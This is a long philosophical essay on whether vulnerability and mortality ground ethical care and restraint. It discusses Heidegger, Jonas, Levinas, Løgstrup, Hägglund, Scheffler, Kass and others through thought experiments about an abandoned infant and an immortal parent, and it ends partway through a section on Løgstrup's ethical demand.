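# Vulnerability and Mortality as Grounds of Ethical Care and Restraint

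## What does it mean to say that vulnerability grounds ethics?

The ethics of vulnerability is a family of views in moral philosophy which hold that people owe one another care and restraint because living beings can suffer harm and will die. Most of the modern sources are European and date from the twentieth century. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger put the awareness of one's own death at the centre of his account of human existence. Emmanuel Levinas in France and Knud Ejler Løgstrup in Denmark started from the other person, whose vulnerability to us already places a demand on us. Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, traced value back to the organism that has to keep itself alive. In the United States, Judith Butler has written since the early 2000s about how precarious life is for bodies that depend on other bodies. The idea has also reached medical policy. In 1998 the partners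 in a research project supported by the European Commission proposed vulnerability as one of four basic principles for bioethics, alongside autonomy, dignity and integrity. Kemp and Rendtorff reprint their text in *The Barcelona Declaration*.

Philosophers who say that vulnerability grounds ethics can mean quite different things, and the largest difference is whose vulnerability they have in mind. They may mean the vulnerability of the moral patient, the being to whom we owe care or restraint, or that of the agent, the being who is to show it. The two are easy to confuse, in good part because most people are both. In *An Environmental Ethics of Vulnerability and Dependence*, an essay on Butler, Meyer speaks of agents and addressees, and notes that each of us is sometimes on the receiving end of another's will and sometimes the one whose will impinges on somebody else.

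### Vulnerability, mortality and finitude

The word "vulnerability" comes from the Latin *vulnus*, a wound. It means openness to harm, and so dependence on things and people one does not control. Harm includes more than bodily injury. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2014), in *Vulnerability*, list grief, neglect, humiliation and exploitation alongside illness and disability. Mortality means that one can die at any moment and must eventually die. Finitude, the widest of the three terms, means having limits of time, power and knowledge, including mortality. O'Neill (1998), in *Vulnerability and finitude*, observes that finitude has mostly been discussed in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, by writers who deny that we have a God's-eye view of the world, while vulnerability has been discussed in ethics and politics, by writers who object to exaggerated pictures of human independence.

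All three can occur separately, but they occur together in human beings, which makes it easy to argue from one of them to a conclusion about another. A being that did not age could live for ever, yet a fall or a knife could kill it. It would be vulnerable but only half mortal, since it could die at any moment but would not have to. A being that was certain to die on its eightieth birthday, and that nothing could hurt before then, would be vulnerable only if its death counted as a harm. Even then, nobody's kindness or cruelty could change the date. Prometheus, whom Zeus chained to a rock for an eagle to feed on, could plainly suffer but could not die.

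These cases show how arguments about caring differ. If caring requires limited time, the being with the fixed date can care and Prometheus cannot. The reverse is true if caring requires something to fear.

### Kinds of vulnerability

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human; anyone who goes without food and water for more than a few hours suffers. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances. A flood that destroys a family's home makes them vulnerable in any country, but this can last for years in a poor country, while insurance, savings and government help may shorten it in a rich one. Pathogenic vulnerability, which they treat as a subset of the situational, arises from abusive relationships, oppression, or help that backfires. One of their examples is a person with a cognitive disability whose need for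 care puts her at risk of sexual abuse by carers. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the same term to chatbots, because one built to relieve loneliness may displace the friendships that would have relieved it.

Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds also distinguish dispositional (potential) vulnerability from occurrent (actual) vulnerability. All fertile women of childbearing age are dispositionally vulnerable to life-threatening complications in childbirth. Whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable to them depends on her health, her medical history, her income and whether she can get to a hospital.

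Theorists disagree about whom to call vulnerable. Some, including Butler, treat vulnerability as the condition of everyone who has a body. Others, many of them in research ethics, reserve the term for people who need extra protection, arguing that a term that applies to everyone doesn't help identify those people. Critics reply that calling whole groups vulnerable stigmatises them and invites paternalism. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old user who lives alone, manages heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Lists of vulnerable groups handle her case badly because they leave unclear whether the rules for the old, the ill or the isolated should apply. Xu and colleagues follow Florencia Luna, who proposed in 2009 that vulnerability comes in layers. A person is vulnerable to something, in relation to someone, under certain conditions, and can gain or lose layers as those conditions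 change.

In *Vulnerability and the Incompleteness of Practical Reason*, Bagnoli draws a related distinction between constitutive and circumstantial vulnerability. Constitutive vulnerability belongs to being an embodied agent at all. A virus can make us ill, for example, because we have bodies that outside things can affect. Circumstantial vulnerability, which presupposes the constitutive kind, is openness to particular wrongs, such as loss of status or deprivation, that come from discrimination or from a bad situation, such as being a refugee. Constitutive vulnerability is also wider than openness to harm, because Bagnoli includes in it everything through which the world can affect us for good or ill, including our capacities to enjoy things, to recover and to rely on others.

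Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, argues for abandoning the constitutive notion and treating vulnerability as an extrinsic disposition. A disposition is extrinsic when a thing can gain or lose it without changing in itself, as a key loses its power to open a door when somebody changes the lock. On this view, a person might become less vulnerable because a neighbour moved in, even if her own body and mind stayed the same.

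### Grounds, causes and conditions

The ground of an ethical claim is what makes it true or binding, as distinct from what causes people to accept it. Suppose a man recovers from a stroke and begins to visit the sick. His stroke caused the change in him, but it did not make the sick worth visiting, since they already were before he fell ill. Claims about causes are tested by studying people, and claims about grounds by argument. Much of the writing on vulnerability moves between the two, often within a single sentence, because "we care since we are vulnerable" can express either.

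A claim that vulnerability grounds something may treat it as a necessary condition, without which the thing could not exist, or as a sufficient condition, which is enough for it. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds report Martha Nussbaum's view that only a mortal and vulnerable being could have the kind of dignity human beings have. This makes vulnerability necessary for that dignity but leaves open whether everything vulnerable has it. The political theorist Robert Goodin comes closer to claiming sufficiency. In his 1985 account, I have duties to another person because they depend on my actions and choices, whether or not I ever agreed to anything. He wrote that such duties are "things that just happen to you". Bagnoli treats vulnerability as necessary for the need for norms. She argues that if we were not vulnerable, we would need no laws or principles because we would get things right without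 them. Vulnerability here is chiefly the agent's own liability to go wrong.

Philosophers who agree that the vulnerable have claims on us disagree about whether vulnerability is the source of those claims. Goodin and the feminist philosopher Eva Kittay think it is. Others treat vulnerability as a signal of claims that rest on something else, such as need or the wrongness of harm. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds find the signal view more plausible, though they do not argue for it in their introduction. The two views can be hard to distinguish, as Goodin's own position shows. He defines vulnerability as susceptibility to harm to one's interests, and as a consequentialist he already thinks that we ought to promote the satisfaction of interests.

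Accounts also differ on whether vulnerability is supposed to ground care, restraint or both. Care is concern for another's good that moves one to act for it. Restraint is not using a power one has to harm or dominate another. The Barcelona Declaration calls for both, since it asks for assistance to the vulnerable as well as non-interference. A passer-by who leaves a drowning man alone shows restraint without care, while a father who locks in his grown daughter for her own good may care about her a great deal but shows no restraint. Restraint can also come from fear, habit or lack of interest, without any concern for the other person.

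### Four claims

With these distinctions in hand, the slogan that vulnerability grounds ethics breaks up into at least four claims:

1. Your vulnerability gives me a reason to help you, or at least not to hurt you.
2. My own vulnerability makes me able to care, or willing to.
3. Because all of us are vulnerable, each of us has a reason to accept rules that protect everyone.
4. My own vulnerability lets me understand what harm is to you.

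The claim about reasons rests on the patient's vulnerability alone. The claims about caring and understanding rest on the agent's vulnerability, and the claim about rules requires both parties to be vulnerable, though not equally. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Writers often combine several meanings of this claim without distinguishing them. One example is the article on vulnerability in the text that Kemp and Rendtorff reprint. It opens with the finitude and fragility of life, which in beings capable of autonomy "grounds the possibility and necessity for all morality". It then adds a moral principle that requires care for the vulnerable. The article does not explain how to get from the first idea, which concerns those who can act morally, to the second, which concerns everyone whose autonomy, dignity or integrity can be threatened.

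### An adult and an infant

Suppose a woman walking in the mountains finds an infant in a hut, abandoned by someone who will not return. The nearest village is a day away, she has no phone, and nobody will ever learn what she does. The infant is cold and hungry, and she has a blanket and some milk powder. Jonas also used the newborn as his model case of responsibility. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds would call the infant's need for food and warmth an inherent vulnerability, its being alone in a hut a situational one, and both occurrent. Why should she help?

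The most direct answer is that the infant itself is vulnerable. It will die without milk and warmth, and that is a reason to provide them. Goodin's version also explains why the duty falls on the woman in the hut. He assigns the duty of protection to anyone in a position to help, and above all to those to whom the person in need is most vulnerable, which here means her alone.

Her own vulnerability explains why she doesn't walk on. She has been cold and hungry herself, and other people once fed her, so the crying troubles her and she is willing to lose a day over it. A passer-by with a different history might feel nothing, but whether he would have any less reason to stop is a separate question. On a stronger version of the claim, any concern requires vulnerability, so a being with nothing at stake in its own life could not care about anything and therefore could not take up a duty.

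Understanding what someone needs is different from being willing to help. Because she has been cold herself, she can guess what the infant's shivering means and reach for the blanket. But someone could use the same knowledge cruelly, and someone eager to help could still get it wrong. She knows from eating honey that it doesn't harm her, but it can give an infant botulism, so her own experience would mislead her about what is safe for the infant.

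The claim about shared rules is the hardest to apply to the infant. In its best-known form it rests on mutual advantage, so that rules of restraint bind because each party gains when all parties keep them, but the infant cannot keep a rule or threaten to break one. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds attribute a similar complaint to Kittay, who objects that social contract theories derive obligations from reciprocity among equals and so have trouble with people who cannot reciprocate. A defender can say that every adult was once an infant, and that many will have children or become helpless in old age, so all of them gain from a rule that whoever finds an abandoned child must look after it. That gives the woman a reason to support the rule in public, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to keep it in the hut, where no one is watching. Other versions of the claim do not rely on mutual advantage.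 Kittay proposes a wider reciprocity, which she calls *doulia*, in which society supports those who care for dependents because caring makes them vulnerable too. On this view, others ought to look after the woman when she looks after the infant.

In another version of the case, the woman is like the gods of older philosophy. She will never die, and cold, hunger, falls and other people cannot injure her. The infant is the same as before.

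She still has a reason to help the infant, since that reason depended only on the infant's need and her ability to help. If anything, there is less reason not to help, because the rescue no longer puts her at risk. But mutual advantage no longer gives her a reason for restraint. Other people's restraint doesn't make her any safer, so she has no need to offer her own in return. *Doulia* also loses part of its point, because caring no longer exposes her to anything society would have to protect her from. Yet her restraint matters more than before, since neither the infant nor anyone in the village could stop her from doing as she liked.

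Her willingness and her understanding depend on her history. If she became unharmable this morning, she remembers being cold and still has her habits of sympathy. If she has always been unharmable, she has to learn about cold by watching and asking, but she would not necessarily be indifferent or ignorant. The claim that vulnerability makes people care does not imply that she would walk on, unless vulnerability is also necessary for caring.

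"Unharmable" might mean only that no blow can injure her body. If she comes to care whether the infant lives, its death would still be a loss that hurts her. She would be unharmable in every respect only if she had nothing to lose from its death, and philosophers can disagree about whether feeding the infant would then still be care.

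## Does having to die make caring possible?

Most arguments that link care to death go back to Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger used "care" for something that even a person who cares about nobody has. This is partly why his claim differs from the view readers often credit to him, that people can care about things only because they will die. That view comes from later writers such as Martin Hägglund and Samuel Scheffler, and it would cast doubt on whether a woman who could not die could really care for the infant in the hut.

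### Care and death in *Being and Time*

Heidegger calls the kind of being each of us is *Dasein*, an ordinary German word for existence. A person has to lead some life or other, and how it goes matters to her even when she avoids thinking about it. He calls the structure of such a life *Sorge*, the German word for care or worry, and gives it three parts. We are ahead of ourselves, because we act for the sake of what we are not yet, as a student nurse does when she revises for an exam. We are already in a world we did not choose, with a body, a language and a past. And we are absorbed in what is in front of us, such as the bus we have to catch. A miser has *Sorge* as much as a nurse does, and so does a man who has withdrawn from everyone, since withdrawing is his way of leading his life.

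Death comes in through a puzzle about being ahead of oneself. As long as a person lives, part of her life is still outstanding, and when nothing is outstanding she is no longer there. It seems that she can never have her life in view as a whole. Heidegger answers that death is more than the event at the end. It is a possibility she lives with from the start, the possibility of having no more possibilities. He gives it five features:

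- It is my own. Nobody can do my dying for me. A soldier may die in my place, but my death is still ahead of me.
- It is non-relational. The roles and ties that usually carry me along cannot carry me through it.
- I cannot get past it to some further possibility.
- It is certain.
- It is indefinite, since it can come at any moment.

Heidegger treats death as certain but indefinite in its timing. As it stands, his analysis doesn't fit a person who never aged and could die only by accident, since their death would not be certain, or a person whose date of death was fixed.

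Heidegger thinks people usually hide from themselves the fact that they will die. They say that "one dies", which is true of everyone but seems to concern nobody in particular, and they tell a dying friend that he will soon be back at work. When I face up to death, which Heidegger calls anticipation, I see that my time will end and that nobody else can live my life for me, any more than they can die my death. I can then no longer decide what to do by pointing to what people generally do, and I have to answer for my life myself. Heidegger uses the word "resoluteness" for accepting this responsibility.

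Sartre objected in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that death has no special power to single anyone out. He wrote that nobody can love for me, in the same sense that nobody can die my death. If he is right, a being that never died could still be singled out, for instance by a promise that only it could keep. Heidegger describes only the lives of people who die, and he says that his analysis leaves open whether anything comes after death.

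Heidegger's account includes other people from the beginning. He calls our dealings with them solicitude (*Fürsorge*), a word that in everyday German also means welfare work. When one person does something for another, solicitude can take two extreme forms. Suppose a son notices his widowed father struggling with the household bills. He might take them over and pay them himself, which Heidegger calls leaping in. This relieves the father but can leave him dependent and dominated, even if neither of them notices. Or the son might sit down with his father until he can run the household again. Heidegger calls this leaping ahead and says it frees the other person for his own *Sorge*.

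### Why Heidegger did not call this ethics

Heidegger presents his analysis as ontology, the study of what it is to be something, and denies that he is telling anyone how to live. He uses "guilt", for example, to mean a condition that everyone is in. Each of us has to take over a life whose starting point we did not choose, and taking one path means giving up others. He holds that this condition makes both moral goodness and moral evil possible, so it can hardly be a reason to choose one over the other. Solicitude is just as neutral, since it includes helping people, working against them and passing them by in the street.

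Heidegger's vocabulary makes the denial hard to believe. He calls some lives authentic and others inauthentic, and he says that conscience calls us from one to the other. Martinez, in *An "Authentic" Problem in Heidegger's Being and Time*, finds a tension between Heidegger's describing authenticity as one way of existing and his prescribing it as an ideal. If it is an ideal, Martinez argues, we have reason to doubt that *Sorge* is the structure that already unifies every human life. Heidegger admits in *Being and Time* that a particular ideal of existence lies behind his analysis, though he doesn't think this discredits it.

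Even on the most charitable reading, his account gives a condition for ethics but not a ground for it. On his account, only a being whose life is at issue for it can be answerable for what it does, but that doesn't yet explain why the woman in the hut should feed the infant.

### Resolute about what?

Jonas wrote his dissertation under Heidegger and spent much of his later work arguing against him. He objects that resoluteness, in *Being and Time*, is a way of choosing that leaves open what to choose. Karl Löwith, another former pupil, remembered a student joking that he was resolved but did not know on what. Heidegger himself asks what one should resolve on, and replies that this can be determined only in the resolution itself.

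Vogel (2017), in *Evolution and the meaning of being*, collects the passages in which Jonas makes this criticism. Jonas wrote that in Heidegger's early work "will replaces vision", meaning that a resolute person has no good to recognise and so has to create values by choosing, guided only by a changing history. Jonas called this "decisionistic". On this view, a resolute persecutor could be as authentic as a resolute rescuer.

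Jonas also sought to explain how Heidegger arrived there. Older philosophers had told people what to live up to by saying what a human being essentially is, such as a rational animal or a creature made in the image of God. According to Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017), Jonas thought that existentialism could no longer do this because it denied that there is any such essence. *Reading Heidegger against the Grain* (2021) puts more emphasis on Jonas's view of modern science. Once scientists had reduced nature to what they could measure and manipulate, nothing outside human beings seemed to have any value, and Jonas read Heidegger's philosophy as a reaction to that loss. This left human beings as the only ones who care, facing death in an indifferent universe, and Jonas thought that caring in such a world had no point.

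Heidegger's conduct gave the complaint its force. He became rector of Freiburg University in 1933 and joined the Nazi party, and his biographer Rüdiger Safranski thinks Heidegger saw this as applying his philosophy. Safranski writes, in a passage quoted in First Things' *Heidegger’s decision*, that for Heidegger the act of deciding came first and the reason was little more than a trigger. Jonas called the episode a "catastrophic failure on the part of philosophy" in his memoirs, as quoted in VoegelinView's *The Coherence of Biography and Philosophy*.

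Jonas contrasted Heidegger with Rudolf Bultmann, a Protestant theologian at Marburg. At dinner in the summer of 1933, Jonas told Bultmann and his family that he had just read in the newspaper that the German Association of the Blind had expelled its Jewish members. He began to speak about this betrayal of people who shared the same fate, but stopped because Bultmann had gone deathly pale. Jonas wrote that he knew then that one could rely on Bultmann in matters of elementary humanity.

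None of this refutes *Being and Time*, since a philosopher can misapply his own theory, and Bultmann also drew heavily on Heidegger's analysis of existence. But the two men took much from the same analysis and acted very differently, which is roughly what we would expect if Jonas's complaint is right. If Heidegger's choice in 1933 was a misuse of resoluteness, we should be able to point to something in the concept that explains why. Heidegger does say that a resolute person finds her possibilities in the heritage of her community. That gives her something to choose from, but the heritage can include cruelty as well as kindness.

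Vogel suggests on Heidegger's behalf that people already live in a world where things matter to them, among fellow mortals, and can take this seriously whether or not the universe intended it. Vogel adds that Jonas takes a risk by tying ethics to metaphysics, because anyone unpersuaded by the metaphysics seems to be left with nihilism. This is a fair answer to Jonas's claim that caring needs backing from nature. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that resoluteness is empty, because a committed Nazi also lives in a world where things matter to him.

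Readers who find an ethics in solicitude have a better reply. They point out that Heidegger, just after introducing resoluteness, writes that it lets other people be themselves and makes possible the kind of solicitude that frees them. In his earlier book *The Fragile "We"* (1994), Vogel drew from this an ideal of respect for others that reaches beyond one's own community. Frederick Olafson, in *Heidegger and the Ground of Ethics* (1998), looked for the source of obligation in the fact that human beings exist with one another from the start. The argument is roughly that I cannot be honest about my own existence while ignoring that I share a world with others. Each of them has a life and a death that nobody else can take over. If I treat them as material for my plans, I am deceiving myself about what they are, so I am not resolute in Heidegger's sense.

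This gives resoluteness more content than Jonas allowed, mostly in the form of restraint. It gives people a reason not to run others' lives, even for their own good, but it explains less about care. A tyrant might know that his victims have lives of their own, and the argument needs a further step to show that he is doing wrong and not just being inconsistent. The infant in the hut is also a problem. It cannot yet take over its own life, so someone has to leap in, feed it and decide everything for it, which is the form of solicitude that Heidegger associates with domination. A defender can say that raising a child means leaping in now so that it can lead its own life later. That seems right, but the parent has to judge from the child's needs when to leap in and when to hold back. Levinas thought Heidegger was wrong to start from one's own death, and started from the other person's instead.

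### The claim that only mortals can care

Hägglund's *This Life* (2019) makes the stronger claim, about care in the ordinary sense. He argues that to care about something is partly to believe that one could lose it. A gardener certain that her roses would bloom forever, whatever she did, would have no reason to water them. The same is true of the people we love and of our own lives. An eternal being could lose nothing, so nothing could matter to it, and Hägglund concludes that eternal life would be undesirable even if we could have it. He also thinks that when I ask what to do with my life, I am asking what deserves my time, and that this question matters to me only because my time will run out.

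These are two different conditions, since one requires that the roses be fragile and the other that the gardener's time be limited. Hägglund can treat them as one because he has in mind a being beyond every kind of loss. He distinguishes eternity in this sense from simply living on, and he says that people who want more time with those they love are asking for more of a fragile life. We therefore learn less from his argument about someone who merely never dies.

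In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argues that valuing things involves ranking them, and that we have to rank them because we don't have time to do everything. Our lives also have stages, such as childhood and old age, and much of what we count as success or failure depends on the stage we have reached. Even ideas like health and danger get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die. Scheffler doubts that a life without death would contain values as we know them.

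A thought experiment in the same book complicates this conclusion. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many of their projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless. Yet most people carry on with such projects even though they know they will die. So in some respects, other people's survival matters more to our caring than our own does. Scheffler is predicting how readers would react, but his example suggests that caring depends at least as much on other people living on after us as on our own mortality.

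In his First Things essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, the physician and bioethicist Leon Kass argues that mortality benefits us in four ways. It keeps us interested in life, because more years would not bring proportionately more pleasure. It makes us serious, whereas Homer's immortal gods drift from one passing passion to the next. It deepens our love of beauty and of each other. Finally, it makes virtue possible, because mortals can give their lives for something, either in battle or by spending their limited years on it, and Kass concludes that "the immortals cannot be noble".

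Kass allows exceptions. A strong desire to understand may need no deadline, and the best friendships seem able to grow without limit, though he wonders whether friends also need to share a common fate. This is a large concession for a theory of care, because friendship is one of the main forms of concern for another person. Kass also calls the limit on our time a "necessary spur" for many people, which makes it a cause of what they do. But even if some people work only when they have a deadline, it doesn't follow that the deadline gives their work its value.

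Martha Nussbaum once argued that virtues such as courage and justice depend at least partly on mortality, in an essay on the Roman poet Lucretius that became a chapter of *The Therapy of Desire* (1994). Beings who could not die would lack courage, she wrote, since courage is a way of acting in the face of death and grave danger. They would also lack much of justice, which often concerns distributing food and other things people need to survive. Their friendships would change, since nobody could risk her life for a friend. In "The Damage of Death" (2013), she withdrew the argument and counted it among the false consolations that philosophers offer for death. She had come to think that a deathless life could still contain enough struggle and difficulty to sustain human values.

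### What immortals could still lose

Her change of mind seems right. Prometheus could not die, but he knew that Zeus might punish him when he stole fire for human beings, and his act seems to have had everything courage requires. Immortals would also need justice, since they could still imprison, cheat or humiliate one another. A life sentence would be worse for them than for mortals, because death would never end it.

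An immortal could still lose what she cares about. Her friend could move away or turn against her, and her theatre company could go bankrupt. Even a whole way of life can collapse while the people who lived it survive, as the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes in *Radical Hope*. Lear argues that our projects make sense only within a culture, so when the culture breaks down, nothing we do can count as succeeding or failing at them.

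Hägglund or Scheffler could reply that an immortal always gets another chance. If her theatre company fails, she can found a new one in a hundred years, so she has lost very little. This has some force for projects that can be repeated, but many goods are available only at a particular time. She can see her brother married only on the day he marries, and if she breaks a promise to him, making a new one later does not keep the first. Pain is an even clearer case, because an hour of toothache hurts for an hour however many painless centuries follow it. A friend who can stop it has a reason to do so now.

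Bernard Williams raised a different worry, about whether an immortal could go on caring. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept the play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, at the age of 42 for three centuries. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

Williams distinguishes categorical desires from desires that depend on our being alive anyway, such as wanting a comfortable chair for as long as we have to sit around. A categorical desire, such as a wish to finish a book or raise a child, gives a person a reason to stay alive. Williams argues that an immortal would face a dilemma. If her character stays much the same, everything that could happen to a person of that character will eventually have happened to her, and her categorical desires will run out. If her character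 changes enough to keep her interested, the future person's life may not satisfy any desire she has now, so she has no reason to look forward to it.

John Martin Fischer answers both halves of the argument in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). Some pleasures are self-exhausting. A person may climb a mountain to prove that she can, and then have no wish to do it again. Others are repeatable, such as music, good food, sex and, for some people, prayer, if she leaves enough time between them. An endless life could mix these pleasures without becoming boring. As for change, people already look forward to futures in which they will have different interests, if the change is gradual and happens for reasons they can accept.

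Fischer only needs to show that boredom is not inevitable, and his reply does so, though nobody can know how anyone would feel after ten thousand years. Even if Williams is right, his case proves less about care than it may seem to. His heroine stopped caring after three hundred years, but while she still cared, having so much time ahead did not make her any worse at it. She could also die by refusing the elixir, so her indifference cannot have come from being unable to die.

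### An immortal parent and a mortal child

Suppose a woman can feel pain and grief but will never grow old or die, though her six-year-old son will. His school play is on Thursday, the same evening that a pianist she has always wanted to hear is performing.

The immortal mother has unlimited time, but only a little of it with her son. She can hear other pianists for as long as there are people, but he will be six for only a few more months. Scheffler thinks anyone who values things must rank them, and her son's short life forces her to rank the play against the concert. The choice may even be easier for her than for a mortal mother, who might never get another chance to hear music like that. She also meets Hägglund's condition of having something to lose, because, unlike most parents, she expects to bury her child and then live without him for ever.

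She cannot give her life for him. She could push him out of the way of a car and take the blow, which would hurt and need courage, but she would survive. A mortal father who spends fifteen years bringing up a child also gives up a large share of all the time he has, while she gives up none. If nobility depends on what a person sacrifices, as Kass suggests, the father's care is nobler than hers. But the boy needs somebody to come to the play, and she comes. Care doesn't have to involve great sacrifice. Sacrifice matters mainly as evidence of care, because her son might find it harder to tell how much he means to someone who has endless evenings to spend.

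Kass also calls the wish to stay young for ever hostile to children, because children are the people who will take our place. If an immortal mother runs the family firm, her son may wait all his life to inherit it. She would have to choose to step aside, a restraint that other parents never need because they make room by dying. But Kass is criticizing people who want agelessness for themselves, and she may never have asked for it. She could also hand over the firm when her son is forty.

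She might also misunderstand him. At fifty he may be in a hurry to finish things, and she may be slow to see why, since she has never had to hurry. She cannot show him how to face death by facing her own. She would have to learn from him what that is like, much as a healthy parent has to learn from a sick child what the illness is like.

Her concern might not last. Kass observes that even healthy and successful people lose their capacity for indignation as they age, because they have seen it all before. By her four-hundredth child, she might no longer bother with school plays. Parents don't usually love a third child less because they already have two, but that is weak evidence about the four-hundredth. If her concern did wear out, the later children would be worse off, but that wouldn't show that she had never cared for the first.

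If her son could not die either, she would still have plenty to do for him as long as he could get a toothache, lose his friends or fail at something he loves. She would have nothing to do for him only if nothing could make his life better or worse. At each step, whether she can care for him depends on what can happen to him, not on whether she will die.

Her own vulnerability is harder to dismiss because she, like the woman in the hut, can be hurt through the child she cares for. But this vulnerability may be a result of caring rather than something she needed in order to start. She could not have been hurt through him before he was born.

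## How can another person's vulnerability bind me?

The immortal mother has something to do for her son because he is vulnerable. That doesn't explain why helping him should be a duty, or why the duty should be hers. Emmanuel Levinas and Knud Ejler Løgstrup looked for the explanation in the meeting of two people, before either has made a promise or accepted a rule. Levinas, a Lithuanian-born French philosopher, had studied with Heidegger. He spent most of the Second World War as a prisoner of war, while the Nazis and their collaborators murdered his parents and brothers in Lithuania. Løgstrup, a Danish theologian and former parish pastor, had also attended Heidegger's lectures.

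### The face

In his first major book, *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas traces obligation to what he calls the face. By this he means a person's being someone in her own right, however I classify her, and not her physical features. I can describe a woman as a nurse, a customer or my neighbour's sister, and each description fits her into a scheme I already have. Breuer (2018), in *Towards a Vulnerability-Centred Phenomenological Ethics*, quotes Levinas's shortest statement of the idea, "you are you". Mèlich (2014) infers in *La condición vulnerable* that once I recognise a face as belonging to some kind of person, I am dealing with a moral category and no longer with an ethical demand. Butler later used Levinas's idea to ask whose deaths the public mourns.

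Levinas thinks that the face is exposed to murder and also forbids it. The exposure is easy to understand, since a bullet goes through a person as it goes through anything else. Derrida (1999), in *Adieu to Emmanuel Levinas*, cites his phrase for it, an "exposure to death, without defense". The prohibition is harder to understand. When I break a thing or use it up, I show that I have power over it. A murderer, as Levinas describes him, wants power over someone whose view of him he cannot control. If he kills her, he does not gain that power, because she is no longer there for him to master. She resisted him by being someone other than him, not by being strong. Levinas calls this resistance ethical, meaning that we may not kill, even though we can and people often do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* describes the other person's gaze as both a command and a plea,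 even when nobody speaks.

The point about the murderer's failure applies only to some murders. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper for the money in the till gets what he wanted. If shooting her is wrong, the reason must lie in her rather than in any failure of his, and Levinas has to rely on our seeing this when we look at her.

Levinas also calls the relation asymmetrical, meaning that I may ask more of myself than of anyone else. His examples of the other person come from the Bible: the widow, the orphan, the stranger and the poor man. Carbone (2021) notes in *Il faut défendre la subjectivité* that the "I" who meets them is rich or powerful. My responsibility grows as I take it on. Someone who starts visiting a lonely old man, for example, soon learns about his unpaid bills and his leaking roof. From the old man's side, I am the other person, and he may owe me just as much. But Levinas says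 that this is the old man's affair, and that I can't wait for him to do his duty before I do mine. This sets Levinas apart from theories of mutual advantage.

### Whose death comes first

Heidegger started from my own death and argued that we never really experience the deaths of other people, since at most we are there beside them. Levinas reversed this order in his lectures of the 1970s, calling the death of the other person the first death, the one that concerns me before my own does.

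Levinas's reasons have much to do with tyranny. *Ethics as the Task of Being Human* (Perpich, 2025) traces his idea that the human will is "unheroic" from his essays of the 1950s into *Totality and Infinity*. People in the camps did not die as Socrates did, with a clear mind and his friends around him. Hunger, threats and bribes can change what a person wants, until he obeys without noticing that he is obeying. Levinas therefore considered suffering, not death, the will's hardest test, and he thought that facing my own death does nothing to protect me or anyone else from a tyrant. Whom I might die for, or leave to die, can matter more to me than my own death.

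A follower of Heidegger could answer that I understand what a dying stranger stands to lose only because my own life matters to me. That may be true of some people, though a child can be terrified by her grandmother's death before she realizes that she will die too. Even if it is true of everyone, it is a claim about how I come to understand death, and it doesn't follow that my own death should come first when I decide what to do.

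### From the other's skin to mine

Levinas mostly treats the other person as the vulnerable one in *Totality and Infinity*, but in *Otherwise than Being* (1974) it is mostly the self. According to Perpich, the widow of the earlier book is vulnerable because of her circumstances, having lost a husband's protection, while the "I" of the later one is vulnerable because it has a skin. People caress and wound us through the skin, and we can't choose not to feel it. Levinas calls this openness sensibility, and it includes enjoyment as well as pain.

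Levinas thinks that other people have affected me before I can decide anything. I cannot have agreed to be responsible, because there was never a time when I was free of them. He rejects the familiar picture of how we become responsible, in which I am first a self-contained person, then notice others, and then decide whether to do anything for them. He calls the responsible person a hostage, and uses the word "substitution" for answering in another's place, even for what the other has done.

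At a discussion in 1975, an audience member asked Levinas how someone so vulnerable could be responsible, given that people who are suffering can't do anything. According to Carbone, Levinas replied that he used the word "vulnerable" to describe a subject who is not master of himself, because someone never affected by others would come to treat them as objects. *A Levinasian Reconstruction of the Political Significance of Vulnerability* (2018) explains this answer by distinguishing suffering *by* from suffering *for*. A man with toothache suffers by his tooth and may be no use to anybody, but a father who lies awake because his daughter has toothache suffers for her and gets up to find the painkillers.

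This explains how vulnerability can move a person to act, but being affected by someone is different from being responsible for her. My neighbour's drumming affects me through the wall, but I am not responsible for it. Levinas's favourite image is a pregnant woman, who cannot help feeling the child and also sustains it. Perpich concedes that he may be building into this image the responsibility he claims to find. She also finds that vulnerability merges into responsibility in his text because he puts the two side by side, not because one entails the other. Part of the difficulty is that Levinas exaggerated on purpose, and it is hard to say what would count against a deliberate exaggeration. *A Levinasian Reconstruction of the Political Significance of Vulnerability* describes exaggeration as his method, a way of pushing an idea until it no longer fits the ordinary picture of a self looking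 after its interests.

### Løgstrup on trust

Løgstrup begins with less dramatic cases. In *The Ethical Demand* (1956), he observes that we normally trust one another, even strangers. If I ask a passer-by the way to the station, I believe her unless I have a special reason to suspect she is misleading me. I didn't choose to trust people after weighing the risks, but my trust still gives her a little power over me, because she can make me miss my train.

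Talking to someone also involves trust. When I speak to another person, I take a certain tone and hope that she will respond to it. In an example Løgstrup takes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*, Leonard Bast, a poor clerk, goes to tea with two well-off sisters, hoping to talk about books. They have invited him so that they can warn him that his employer is about to fail. He loses his temper and accuses them of trying to get business information out of him. Løgstrup thinks accusations like this hide something more embarrassing, in this case that Bast had let the sisters see what he hoped for and they had not responded to it. Although they meant well and broke no rule, they let him down when some of his happiness depended on them.

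In his essay *Humanism and Christianity*, Løgstrup writes that any contact with someone puts part of that person's life in our power. That part may be only a passing mood or, with a small child, how the rest of the child's life goes.

I cannot give up this power, because ignoring someone is one way of using it. I can only use it for the other person's good or for my own ends. According to Løgstrup, the demand that I use it for her good comes with the power. He says the demand has four features.

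- It is silent. What the other person needs may differ from what she asks for. Martin, in *Løgstrup's Unfulfillable Demand*, points out that the wounded man in the parable of the Good Samaritan could be unconscious and the Samaritan would still face the demand.
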